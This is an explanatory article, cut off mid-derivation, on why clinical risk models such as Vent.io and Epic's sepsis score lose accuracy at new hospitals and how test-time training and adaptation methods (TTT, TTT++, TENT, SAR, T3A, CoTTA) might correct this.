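# Test-time training for clinical risk prediction across hospitals

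## Why does a clinical risk model lose accuracy at a different hospital?

A clinical risk model uses a patient's hospital records to estimate the probability of an event within a set time, such as death, sepsis (organ failure triggered by an infection) or the need for a breathing machine. Developers fit the model to past patients whose outcomes are known. Many models are built from the records of one hospital or a small group of them, and when another hospital installs one, it often ranks patients' risk less accurately or gives probabilities that are too high or too low. Test-time training and test-time adaptation are attempts to correct this by adjusting the model, or just its output, using data from the new hospital's patients before their outcomes are known.

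How much test-time training can help depends on why the model lost accuracy, which can happen for several quite different reasons. The source hospital is the one whose records were used to train the model, and the target hospital is the one where staff use it. Distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use.

### An hourly risk of needing a ventilator

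Suppose a woman in intensive care with pneumonia is breathing 28 times a minute. Her oxygen saturation is 91%, and her blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly, is 28 milligrams per decilitre. Her doctors want to predict whether she will need a ventilator, with a tube in her windpipe, within 24 hours. An early prediction gives them time to try gentler forms of oxygen support and make sure a ventilator is free.

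Researchers at the University of California San Diego built Vent.io, a model that predicts which intensive care patients will need a ventilator (Lam, Lu and colleagues, 2024, *Development, deployment, and continuous monitoring of a machine learning model*). It makes its first prediction four hours after admission to intensive care and a new one every hour after that. Its 292 inputs include 50 vital signs and laboratory values, demographic details, 62 possible existing illnesses and 12 classes of drug. For each of the 50 measurements, the software also computes the average over the past 72 hours, the change since the last reading, and the time since the measurement was last taken. It groups readings into one-hour bins and takes the median if an hour has several. If an hour has none, it carries the last value forward for up to 24 hours and after that fills in an average. A small neural network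 turns these inputs into a risk score, and a score above a fixed threshold raises an alert. The developers set the threshold to catch about 60% of the patients who go on to need a ventilator.

The model reached an AUROC of 0.908 in San Diego but 0.73 on MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients from a Boston hospital.

### What the accuracy figures measure

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random patient with the event gets a higher risk than a random patient without it. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Here are five invented patients:

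| Patient | Went on a ventilator? | Model's risk | Same risk, tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| B | no | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| C | yes | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| D | no | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| E | no | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Patients A and C went on a ventilator and patients B, D and E did not, which makes six pairs of one ventilated and one unventilated patient. The model ranks A above B, D and E, and ranks C above D and E but not B. It orders five of the six pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 0.83.

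AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, also measures ranking, but it depends on how rare the event is. One common way to compute it is to go down the list from the highest risk and, at each patient who went on a ventilator, calculate the share of patients so far who did. The share is 1 of 1 at A and 2 of 3 at C, so the average is 0.83, which matches the AUROC by coincidence. Now suppose the ward had ten patients like B, ten like D and ten like E. The AUROC stays at 0.83 because C still ranks below the Bs and above the Ds and Es. But C now comes after ten false alarms, so the share there is 2 of 12 and the AUPRC falls to 0.58. *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) reports the AUPRC alongside the AUROC because for rare outcomes it tracks more closely how many alerts are right. However, AUPRCs from two hospitals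 with different event rates cannot be compared directly.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates. If a model gives 100 patients a 10% risk of ending up on a ventilator, about ten of them should. In the table, the model's five risks add up to 0.67 expected events, but two occurred, so the risks are too low by a factor of three. Elayan and colleagues distinguish two measures of calibration. Calibration-in-the-large measures whether the risks are too high or too low on average, and the calibration slope measures whether they are too spread out (a slope under 1) or too bunched together (a slope over 1).

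The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Patient A contributes $(1-0.30)^2 = 0.49$, patient C contributes 0.81, the other three contribute very little, and the mean is 0.27. Predicting 40%, the true rate in this ward, for all five patients would score 0.24. The model scores worse than that constant prediction, even though it ranks five of the six pairs correctly.

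Tripling the risks, as in the last column, fixes most of that. The expected events now add up to 2.01 and the Brier score drops to 0.18, but the AUROC stays the same because the order of the patients has not changed. The reverse happens when a model moves to a new hospital. Any change that shifts all the risks up or down together keeps the AUROC the same but makes every individual risk wrong. It also changes which patients trigger alerts. With a threshold of 0.25, the model's original risks trigger an alert only for A, while the tripled risks trigger alerts for A, B and C.

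Brier scores from different hospitals are hard to compare because they depend on how common the event is. Predicting 5% for every patient gives a score of 0.0475 at a hospital where 5% have the event, and predicting 15% gives 0.1275 where 15% have it. A lower Brier score at the first hospital may mean only that the event was less common there.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let $X$ be the model's inputs, and let $Y = 1$ if the patient goes on a ventilator within 24 hours. The model is trained on source-hospital data to estimate $P(Y \mid X)$, the risk for given measurements. $P_S$ and $P_T$ denote probabilities at the source and target hospitals.

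Covariate shift means that the mix of measurements differs but the risk for given measurements does not:

$$P_S(X) \neq P_T(X), \qquad P_S(Y \mid X) = P_T(Y \mid X).$$

A hospital with a large cancer centre, for example, admits more frail patients with abnormal blood counts than the general hospital where the model was built. A model trained on limited data fits best for the kinds of patient the source hospital treated most, so it makes more errors on the kinds it rarely treated. Elayan and colleagues give the extreme case of a model built on adults and used on children. They point out that with unlimited training data and some overlap between the two groups of patients, a correctly specified model would find the right $P(Y \mid X)$ everywhere, so in principle the difference in patients should do no harm.

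Label shift means that the event rate differs, while patients with the event look the same in both hospitals, and so do patients without it:

$$P_S(Y) \neq P_T(Y), \qquad P_S(X \mid Y) = P_T(X \mid Y).$$

*Adaptive Test-Time Training for Predicting Need for Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* (Lu and Nemati, 2025) reports a ventilation rate of 5.2% in the cohort used to train its model and 15.4% in MIMIC-IV, which comes from a Boston hospital. If ventilated patients in Boston had the same vital signs and blood results as ventilated patients at the source hospital (a strong assumption), every patient's odds of needing a ventilator would be higher in Boston by the same factor, and rescaling the model's output could correct for it.

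Concept shift means that the same measurements carry a different risk at the new hospital, $P_S(Y \mid X) \neq P_T(Y \mid X)$, and no common factor explains the difference. The ventilator example is especially prone to this because putting a patient on a ventilator is partly a decision. Suppose doctors at the target hospital give patients like the woman with pneumonia a day of high-flow oxygen through the nose before they consider a breathing tube. Her lungs would be in the same state at either hospital, but she is less likely to be on a ventilator tomorrow at the target hospital. Patients whom nasal oxygen would not help have the same risk at both. Lu and Nemati identify changes in clinical practice as a weakness of their adaptation method.

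### When and what staff measure

The three definitions don't account for the fact that $X$, in a hospital record, depends on the staff as well as the patient, because staff decide which tests to order and how often. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) calls this process of observation "clinical presence" and analyzes what happens when it differs between settings.

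Let $X$ be the measurements that staff could have taken and $X^*$ the ones in the record. The two are connected by $O$, a list of which measurements staff took, and $E$, the time since they last took any. In a clinical presence shift, only the staff's measurement habits, $P(E, O)$, change. The patients stay the same, so $P(X)$ does not change, and neither does $P(Y \mid X, E, O)$, the risk given the patient's true state and the pattern of observation. But the model receives only $X^*$, and both $P(X^*)$ and $P(Y \mid X^*)$ change with the staff's habits.

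Suppose the source hospital measures lactate, a blood value that rises when tissues run short of oxygen, in every patient on arrival, while the target hospital measures it only when a doctor is worried. The lactate values recorded at the target hospital will then be higher because they come from sicker patients, which looks like covariate shift. A missing value at the source hospital meant little more than a lost sample, but at the target hospital it means that a doctor saw the patient and wasn't worried. The same blank field therefore corresponds to a different risk, which is concept shift. Both happen even if the two hospitals have the same kinds of patients. Vent.io is quite directly exposed to this problem, since 50 of its 292 inputs are times since the last measurement.

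Jeanselme and colleagues tested how a change in test ordering affects accuracy within one hospital, using MIMIC-III, an older release of the Boston database. They trained mortality models on patients admitted on weekdays and tested them on patients admitted from Friday evening to Sunday evening, when staff order tests differently. They also trained the same kinds of model on weekend patients and measured the gap between the two in C-index, a relative of the AUROC for survival data. The average gap was 0.011 for a network that also had to predict when the next tests would come, and which ones, and 0.016 for a network that ignored the pattern of testing. They conclude that ignoring the pattern makes a model transfer less well, contrary to the common advice to leave out such unstable information. The evidence for that is thin. The standard deviations are around 0.01, about as large as the gaps,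 and a network that only took the timing as extra input also had a gap of 0.011. The change from weekdays to weekends is also much smaller than a change of hospital.

### Faults in the data pipeline

Some apparent shift between hospitals comes from the software that prepares data for the model, not from patients or doctors. Each hospital has its own software for collecting results, translating codes, grouping readings by hour and filling in missing values.

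The simplest cause is a difference in units. Most European laboratories report urea in millimoles per litre, so the woman's urea nitrogen of 28 milligrams per decilitre, the American unit, would be reported there as 10. Ten is an ordinary value in the American unit, and Vent.io treats high urea nitrogen as a sign of danger, so it would predict a lower risk for her if the result were not converted.

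Errors in code mappings are harder to notice. If the target hospital records albumin, a blood protein and one of the more influential inputs, under a local code that nobody has linked to the model, the software will find no albumin results and fill in the same average for every patient. Time stamps can also differ. One system may log a blood test when the nurse draws the blood and another when the laboratory finishes the test, which moves results into the wrong hour. If a system stores missing values as zero, the model will receive a heart rate of zero whenever the measurement is missing.

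Engineers can repair all of these faults exactly, without patient outcomes, and should do so in the pipeline before anyone adapts the model. The faults are usually easy to spot by comparing each input across the two hospitals. A measurement that differs by a constant factor of 2.8 has a unit problem, and one that is missing in every patient has a mapping problem. The rules for binning values and filling gaps should also be identical at both hospitals, including the 24-hour limit on carrying values forward. Using an adaptation method to compensate for such a fault is a bad idea even where it seems to work, because the correction would be only approximate and might disturb how the model handles other inputs. If the method carried its changes over from patient to patient, the model would also be wrong in the other direction once somebody corrected the unit.

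After the repair, hospitals can still differ substantially in their mix of patients, event rate, and habits of testing and treating. Adaptation or retraining might address these differences. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) compared three intensive-care databases already converted to a common format and found that 18 to 29 of 48 measurements differed between any two. Missing tests also remain, because mapping can't recover the result of a blood test that nobody ordered.

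### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example of a model that performed poorly outside its developer's own data is a sepsis score from Epic Systems, a large American vendor of hospital record software. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the score when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The score had an AUROC of 0.63 and was poorly calibrated. It raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations but still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

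Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Part of the gap between those figures and Michigan's 0.63 came from how sepsis was defined and timed. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one in federal quality reporting and dropped scores that came after a clinician had acted. One of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. The 0.63 therefore reflects both a change of hospital and a change in what $Y$ means, and the study cannot separate their effects.

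*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results in external validations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. Part of this variation was related to the patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the score did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients.

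In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which used a different type of model and could be tuned on a hospital's own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed the new version through 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. All four systems had tuned the model locally before using it, so its accuracy without tuning is unknown. Even with tuning, accuracy varied considerably between sites.

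To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to alert at a score of 14 and another at 37, on a scale that runs to 100. A hospital that copied another site's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few, even though the AUROC was respectable at both sites. The sites also differed in clinical presence. The score is unreliable in the first hour unless a complete blood count has come back, so the developer advises ignoring it until then. The evaluation therefore excluded between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, and adjusting the model's weights would not help those patients.

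Some models still perform well at a different hospital. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested a sepsis model from Duke Health, an academic system in North Carolina, in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community system. The AUROC was above 0.90 at all four sites, and the AUPRC was between 0.18 and 0.25. When the event is rare, a model that ranks patients well can still produce many false alarms.

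### Few outcomes, and late ones

The new hospital can collect outcomes to correct the model, but they accumulate slowly. Vent.io's first month of live use in San Diego included 276 intensive-care encounters and 16 patients who went on a ventilator. Lu and Nemati's test cohorts had 104 such patients in six months at one site and 141 in twenty months at the other.

When few patients have the outcome, it is hard to tell whether a model has got worse. Lu and Nemati (2026), in *Prospective Evaluation of Multimodal Respiratory Failure Prediction*, ran Vent.io at its home hospitals again between October 2024 and May 2025 and found an AUROC of 0.752, far below the earlier 0.908. Only 14 of the 247 encounters ended in ventilation. If each encounter is treated as one observation, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.90, so the model may have lost much of its accuracy or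 almost none.

For a new hospital, Lam and colleagues ask for at least five months of past records, 80% for tuning the model and 20% for testing it. At the rates seen at Lu and Nemati's two sites, five months would yield 35 to 87 ventilated patients, leaving 7 to 17 for testing. Hospitals with years of clean electronic records can use older data. Small hospitals, and those that have just changed their record system or treatment protocol, can't do this, so until they collect more data they have plenty of patients but almost no known outcomes.

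## How can a model adjust itself before any patient outcomes are known?

A hospital that has just installed a model to predict which patients will need a ventilator doesn't have those outcomes yet, but it can use the patients' measurements to check how well the model fits. Software can hide a patient's blood urea nitrogen, have the model estimate it from the other values, and immediately compare the estimate with the real result. A large error suggests that the relationships the model learned at the source hospital don't fit this patient well. The software can then adjust the model's weights to reduce the error, which may also improve the risk estimate.

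Estimating a hidden measurement is an auxiliary task, one whose answers come from the input itself. In test-time training, a form of test-time adaptation, the model learns an auxiliary task during training and trains on it again for each new patient. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method for photographs.

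### Training on a single record

The network has an encoder that turns the input into internal features, a prediction head that turns those features into a risk, and an auxiliary head that uses the same features for the auxiliary task. Sun and colleagues rotated each photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the auxiliary head had to identify the angle. Rotation doesn't apply to patient records, so Lu and Nemati replace some of a patient's measurements with values drawn at random from the data, and the auxiliary head has to recover the originals. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) applies the same idea to images by hiding parts of a picture and reconstructing them.

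At the source hospital, where outcomes are known, developers train all three parts together. Let $\theta_e$, $\theta_m$ and $\theta_s$ be the weights of the encoder, prediction head and auxiliary head, and let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the record and outcome of patient $i$. The loss $l_m$ measures the error of the predicted risk and $l_s$ the error on the auxiliary task:

$$\min_{\theta_e,\theta_m,\theta_s}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\,l_m(x_i,y_i;\theta_m,\theta_e)+l_s(x_i;\theta_s,\theta_e)\,\Big]$$

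At the target hospital a new patient arrives with record $x$ and no outcome. Nobody can compute $l_m$, but $l_s$ needs only the record, so the software adjusts the encoder to reduce it:

$$\theta_e(x)=\arg\min_{\theta_e}\ l_s(x;\theta_s,\theta_e)$$

In practice it takes a few gradient steps from the trained weights and stops well short of the minimum. Sun and colleagues took ten steps per photograph. The adjusted encoder $f$ and the original prediction head $h$ then give the risk:

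$$\hat{y}=h\big(f(x;\theta_e(x));\theta_m\big)$$

The prediction head never changes. The update can alter the features that the encoder computes for a patient, but any given set of features still produces the same predicted risk as at the source hospital.

Training on two tasks also changes the model before it adapts. Sun and colleagues tested their method on 2,000 newly collected photographs meant to match an older test set. The ordinary network misclassified 17.4% of them, the jointly trained network 16.7%, and the jointly trained network with test-time updates 15.9%. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came from the extra task during training. Measuring what the updates add requires a no-update control, which is the same trained network with its updates switched off.

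### A worked example

Suppose a record contains only a breathing rate $x_1$ and a blood urea nitrogen level $x_2$, both in standard deviations above the source hospital's average. The encoder has a single weight $w$ and computes one feature, $z = w x_1$. The auxiliary head uses $z$ as its estimate of $x_2$. The prediction head predicts a risk of $\text{sigmoid}(z-2)$, where $\text{sigmoid}(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. Training at the source hospital has set $w=1$.

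A new patient has $x_1=1$ and $x_2=2$. Her feature is $z=1$, so her predicted risk is $\text{sigmoid}(-1)$, or 26.9%. The auxiliary head estimates her urea nitrogen as 1 when it is 2. The squared error is $(2-w)^2=1$, and its slope with respect to $w$ is $-2(2-w)=-2$. A gradient step of size 0.1 raises $w$ by 0.2, to 1.2. The squared error falls to 0.64, and her predicted risk rises to $\text{sigmoid}(-0.8)$, or 31.0%.

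Ten such steps would bring $w$ to 1.89 and the risk to 47%. The prediction depends heavily on the size and number of steps, and the target hospital has no outcomes for choosing them.

Whether 31.0% is a better prediction than 26.9% depends on the patient's outcome. The log loss, a standard training loss for risk models, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that outcome.

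| Outcome | Log loss at 26.9% | Log loss at 31.0% | Slope of log loss in $w$ | Slope of auxiliary loss in $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 1.31 | 1.17 | −0.73 | −2 |
| No ventilator | 0.31 | 0.37 | +0.27 | −2 |

The update improves her prediction if she ends up on a ventilator and worsens it if she doesn't. The model makes the same update whatever the reason for her high urea nitrogen. An infection might be damaging both her kidneys and her lungs, in which case a higher risk is probably right. Or she might have had kidney disease for twenty years, which has little to do with her breathing.

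### When the two tasks agree

The last two columns of the table show the condition that Sun and colleagues derived. A gradient is the list of a loss's slopes with respect to each weight. If the gradients of the main and auxiliary losses point the same way, a small step that reduces the auxiliary loss also reduces the main one. In the example, both slopes are negative if the patient goes on a ventilator, and they have opposite signs if she doesn't.

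With many weights, "the same way" means that the inner product of the two gradients is positive. Sun and colleagues prove the following for a main loss that is convex and $\beta$-smooth (its gradient changes at a rate of at most $\beta$), with neither gradient longer than $G$. If

$$\langle \nabla l_m(x,y;\theta),\ \nabla l_s(x;\theta)\rangle > \epsilon > 0,$$

then one step of size $\eta=\epsilon/(\beta G^2)$ on the auxiliary loss lowers the main loss. The slope contributes a reduction of more than $\eta\epsilon$, curvature can take back at most $\beta\eta^2G^2/2$, and at this step size the reduction is at least twice as large as what curvature takes back.

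The theorem doesn't cover neural networks because they aren't convex, so Sun and colleagues checked the pattern on 75 sets of artificially corrupted photographs. The inner product had a correlation of 0.93 with the improvement from test-time training when they restored the weights after each photograph, and 0.89 when they carried the changes forward.

Computing the inner product requires labels, and a hospital has no outcomes at that point. Also, a photograph of a dog nearly always shows enough to identify it as a dog, whereas two patients with identical records can have different outcomes. The condition can therefore hold only on average for patients with a given record. In the example, the step lowers the average log loss if more than about 29% of patients like this one go on a ventilator.

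The choice of auxiliary task affects how often the gradients agree. In Sun and colleagues' tests on video frames, test-time training raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% but left accuracy on aeroplanes at 70.2%. Most of the aeroplane pictures had black margins on two sides, which gave the rotation away, and even a person often can't tell which way is up in a picture of a plane in the sky. Predicting hidden measurements can also be too easy or too hard. If the software hides a patient's current heart rate but leaves in the change since the last reading and the 72-hour average, both of which are inputs to Vent.io, the task is nearly trivial. If it hides a lactate that none of the other results predict, the model can only guess. Lu and Nemati try to keep the auxiliary task related to risk prediction by more often hiding the measurements that contribute most to the predicted risk.

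Training a model on the main and auxiliary tasks together doesn't guarantee that updates on the auxiliary task will improve its predictions. *MT3* (2021) compares two auxiliary tasks for images. Updates on the rotation task improved accuracy by 2.3% on average, while updates on a task that compares altered copies of the same image reduced it by 0.5%, and the drop was larger after ten steps.

### What TTT++ added

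*TTT++* (Liu, Kothari and colleagues, 2021) examines how test-time training can fail when the shift is large. The features of the new data then fall in a region where neither the auxiliary head nor the prediction head is accurate. Auxiliary training moves the features to a region where the auxiliary head is accurate again, but there are many such regions, and the prediction head is wrong in some of them.

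Liu and colleagues showed this with a toy problem, two interlocking crescents of points. The main task was to tell which crescent a point belonged to, and the auxiliary task was to tell which side of a straight line it lay on. A small network solved both almost perfectly. They then moved and rotated all the points in 150 ways. Ordinary test-time training corrected for the small shifts, but its benefit shrank quickly as the shifts grew. In one large shift, it moved the boundary between the crescents further from its correct position.

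Their remedy is to keep the features in the region where the heads were trained. After training, the developers store the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the encoder's features over the source data. During use, the software computes the same quantities, $\mu'$ and $\Sigma'$, for the new data and adds a penalty to the auxiliary loss:

$$L_f=\lVert\mu-\mu'\rVert_2^2+\lVert\Sigma-\Sigma'\rVert_F^2$$

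The second term sums the squared differences between corresponding entries of the two matrices. TTT++ applies the same penalty at the output of the auxiliary head. With these penalties, accuracy in the large-shift example rose from 50% to 93%. A source hospital would have to share only the summary, not its patient records.

Liu and colleagues also worked out how accuracy depends on the relation between the tasks. Suppose that after long adaptation the features contain nothing about the outcome beyond the auxiliary answer $s$. The accuracy on the main task is then

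$$\sum_{s}P(s)\sum_{m}P(m\mid s)^2,$$

where $m$ runs over the possible outcomes. If each auxiliary answer goes with one outcome 90% of the time, accuracy is 82%, and if it does so 70% of the time, accuracy is 58%.

The formula assumes that outcomes are equally common in training and in use, that the network solved both tasks perfectly in training, and that the alignment is exact. Ventilator prediction meets none of these assumptions. Ventilation was about three times as common in Boston as in Lu and Nemati's training data, so the average features should differ even if nothing else does, and matching them would remove a difference that should be there.

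Accuracy is also a poor measure for rare events. If 5% of patients have the event and the auxiliary task is useless, the formula still gives an accuracy of 90.5%, the same as raising alerts for a random 5% of patients. Lu and Nemati derived a bound with the same weakness. They show that the error of the best possible classifier is at most half the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the outcome once the auxiliary answer is known. At an event rate of 5.2% with a useless auxiliary task, the bound is 14.7%, while predicting "no ventilator" for everybody is wrong only 5.2% of the time. The auxiliary task would have to remove about two thirds of the uncertainty before the bound fell below 5.2%.

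### Methods for a model that is already trained

Test-time training needs an auxiliary head from the start, and a hospital can't add one to a finished model it has bought. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "fully test-time adaptation" for methods that need no special training beforehand. These methods learn mostly from the model's own predictions.

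**TENT**, by Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, changes the network's normalisation layers. Such a layer subtracts a mean from each internal feature, divides by a standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$. In batch normalisation, the mean and standard deviation normally come from the source data. TENT discards them and computes new ones from each batch of target data. It then adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which make up less than 1% of the weights, by a gradient step that lowers the entropy of the predictions:

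$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. Entropy is highest when the model gives every class the same probability and zero when it is certain, so the step makes predictions more confident. The rationale is that confident predictions on images are more often correct.

A risk model with two outcomes is more confident when its prediction is further from 50%. For the patient in the example, with $w$ as the scale, one entropy step of size 0.1 lowers $w$ from 1 to 0.98 and her risk from 26.9% to 26.5%, whereas the auxiliary step raised her risk to 31.0%. When about 5% of patients have the event, nearly all predicted risks are below 50%, so entropy steps mostly lower them. If continued long enough, entropy minimisation can make the model collapse and predict the same class for everybody.

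**SAR**, by Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, is a more cautious version of TENT. It has three safeguards:

- It learns only from predictions whose entropy is below 0.4 times the natural logarithm of the number of classes, because uncertain predictions tend to produce large, erratic gradients.
- It computes the gradient at slightly altered weights, shifted in the direction that raises entropy most. This favours regions where small changes in the weights make little difference.
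- It restores the original weights if the running average of the entropy gets very low, since a collapsed model is certain about everything.

With two outcomes, the entropy limit is 0.28, so SAR would learn only from patients with a predicted risk below about 8% or above 92%, and not from those in between, for whom a better estimate would be most useful. The restoring rule would also need a new threshold, because a sound model of a rare event usually has low entropy. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) adds penalties to SAR that are meant to prevent collapse in the model's internal features as well.

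**T3A**, which Iwasawa and Matsuo proposed in 2021, uses no gradients. According to Niu, Chen and colleagues, it replaces the network's final layer with one prototype per class, built from the features of the data seen so far. Each new case gets the class whose prototype its features most resemble. The prototypes depend on the model's predictions for earlier cases. If a model predicting ventilator use assigned patients to the "ventilator" class only when their risk exceeded 50%, that class's prototype would be based on very few patients. Lu and Nemati point out that T3A changes only the final step, so it can't repair features that the encoder computes badly.

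*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) presents **CoTTA**, which keeps two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. The student trains to match the teacher's predictions. After each step, the teacher's weights $\theta'$ move slightly toward the student's weights $\theta$ by the update $\theta'\leftarrow\alpha\theta'+(1-\alpha)\theta$, with $\alpha$ close to 1. The teacher is a slowly changing average of past students, so one bad update has little effect on it. The teacher makes the final predictions.

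CoTTA has two further protections. If the original model is unsure about an image, the teacher averages its predictions over 32 randomly altered copies. After every step, each of the student's weights also has a 1% chance of being reset to its original value, so after 100 steps about 63% of them have been reset at least once. Images are easy to alter because a mirrored photo of a dog still shows a dog, but it is less clear how to alter a blood result without changing what it implies about the patient.

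All of these methods became known through tests on images between 2019 and 2023, usually standard test photographs to which researchers had added noise, blur or fog. On one such set, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues reported an error rate of 40.8% without adaptation, 17.5% with test-time training and 14.3% with TENT. These tests are a favourable case because the corruption changes the image but not its correct label or how common each class is, so the shift is purely covariate. On the newly collected, uncorrupted photographs mentioned above, Liu and colleagues found an error rate of 12.1% without adaptation, 13.4% with TENT, 14.1% with new batch statistics alone and 9.5% with TTT++. Differences between hospitals are probably more like the shift to newly collected photographs than like added noise or fog.

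### Keeping or discarding the changes

After the prediction, the software can restore the original weights (reset) or carry the changes on to the next patient (sequential updating). In the example, the second patient might have $x_1=1$ and $x_2=1$, a pair that fits the source model exactly. With a reset, $w$ is 1 again, the auxiliary error is zero, and the patient's predicted risk is 26.9%. With sequential updating, $w$ starts at 1.2 because of the first patient's update, the step lowers it only to 1.16, and the predicted risk is 30.2%.

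Keeping a model's changes from one patient to the next is useful if both patients differ from the training data in the same way. Sun and colleagues compared resetting after each photograph with sequential updating, which keeps the changes and takes a single step per photograph. On corrupted photographs, sequential updating usually did better, and its accuracy was still rising after 50,000 photographs. Niu, Wu and colleagues tested one network on photographs sorted by class. A method that resets after each image raised accuracy from 29.9% to 39.1%, while SAR, which keeps its changes, reached 58.0%.

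Sequential updating also accumulates errors. Wang, Fink and colleagues ran TENT through fifteen kinds of image corruption in a row without resetting the model. Its error rate rose from 37% on the first kind to 90% on the last, while the unadapted model averaged 46% and CoTTA 32.5%. *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* (2023) reports that TENT began to worsen after 10,000 to 20,000 images of a single kind of corruption. CoTTA is also susceptible. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), it performed worse than the paper's own method when the test sequence was repeated 100 times, even with a very slowly changing teacher.

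A hospital could reach such numbers quickly. If each of the 276 encounters in Vent.io's first month had lasted three days, with a prediction every hour, the total would have been nearly 20,000 predictions. Hourly prediction also requires choosing whether to reset the model after each hour or only when the patient leaves, a choice that doesn't come up with photographs. Keeping the changes for the length of one stay would use all of a patient's data without letting it affect predictions for anyone else.

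### Single patients and batches

How many patients an update uses is a separate choice from how long the changes last. Test-time training can work with one record, but TENT can't, because a mean and standard deviation from one patient are meaningless and because the easiest way to lower the entropy of a single prediction is to make the model certain of the outcome it already rated most likely. In Niu, Wu and colleagues' tests, TENT with batch normalisation and batches of one classified 0.1% of images correctly, which is chance level with 1,000 classes, compared with 18.0% for the unadapted network.

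Networks that normalise within each case, known as group or layer normalisation, avoid this particular problem. Sun and colleagues used group normalisation for that reason, and Niu, Wu and colleagues designed SAR for such networks. (Lu and Nemati describe SAR as dependent on batch normalisation, which seems to be a mistake.)

At 276 encounters a month, it would take a week to collect a batch of 64 new patients. The software could use everyone currently in the unit, but they are the same people from one hour to the next. With an event rate of 5.2%, about a third of batches of 20 would also contain no patient who goes on a ventilator. Chance changes in who is in the unit would change the batch statistics, and so the predicted risk of a patient whose own condition was stable. Liu and colleagues partly solve the problem of small batches with a queue that holds the features of the last several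 batches. The software computes the mean and covariance over all of them. On one set of corrupted images, the error with batches of 64 was 40.3% without a queue and 36.0% with a queue of sixteen.

### How researchers now classify the methods

Niu, Chen and colleagues sort the methods by the signal that drives the update, the part of the system it changes, how long the change lasts, and its purpose. The purposes include memory and personalisation as well as adapting to a distribution shift. The table uses the first two criteria and adds what the source hospital has to prepare.

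| Method | Signal | What changes | Preparation at the source hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time training | Auxiliary task | Encoder | Auxiliary head |
| TTT++ | Auxiliary task and stored feature statistics | Encoder | Auxiliary head, mean and covariance of features |
| TENT | Entropy of predictions | Normalisation statistics, scales and shifts | None |
| SAR | Entropy of confident predictions | Scales and shifts | None |
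| T3A | Predicted classes of earlier cases | Class prototypes | None |
| CoTTA | Agreement with a teacher | All weights | None |

They also list feedback from people or the environment as a possible signal, and recommend it where errors are serious and the feedback is reliable. None of these six methods uses it. In a hospital, this feedback would include patient outcomes once they are known.

They conclude that no theoretical result guarantees that test-time adaptation will work in every setting. Each existing result, including the gradient condition, holds for a particular objective, update rule and kind of data. They advise changing as little of the system as the expected shift requires, and avoiding large, lasting changes where the signal is weak or the changes cannot be undone. By that standard, adjusting an entire encoder is hard to justify if the hospitals differ only in how common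 the event is, because adding a single number to every patient's log-odds would be enough.

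## What can be corrected when only the event rate differs?

If label shift is the only difference between two hospitals, one formula corrects every predicted risk without changing the model's weights.

### Multiplying the odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a risk of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Bayes' rule splits the odds for a patient with measurements $X$ into two factors:

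$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid X)}{P(Y=0\mid X)}=\frac{P(X\mid Y=1)}{P(X\mid Y=0)}\times\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)}$$

The first factor compares how often ventilated and unventilated patients have these measurements, and under label shift it is the same at both hospitals. Only the second factor, the overall odds of the event, differs. Dividing the target hospital's equation by the source hospital's therefore cancels the first factor. Let $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ be the event rates at the source and target hospitals, $p$ the model's risk and $p'$ the corrected risk:

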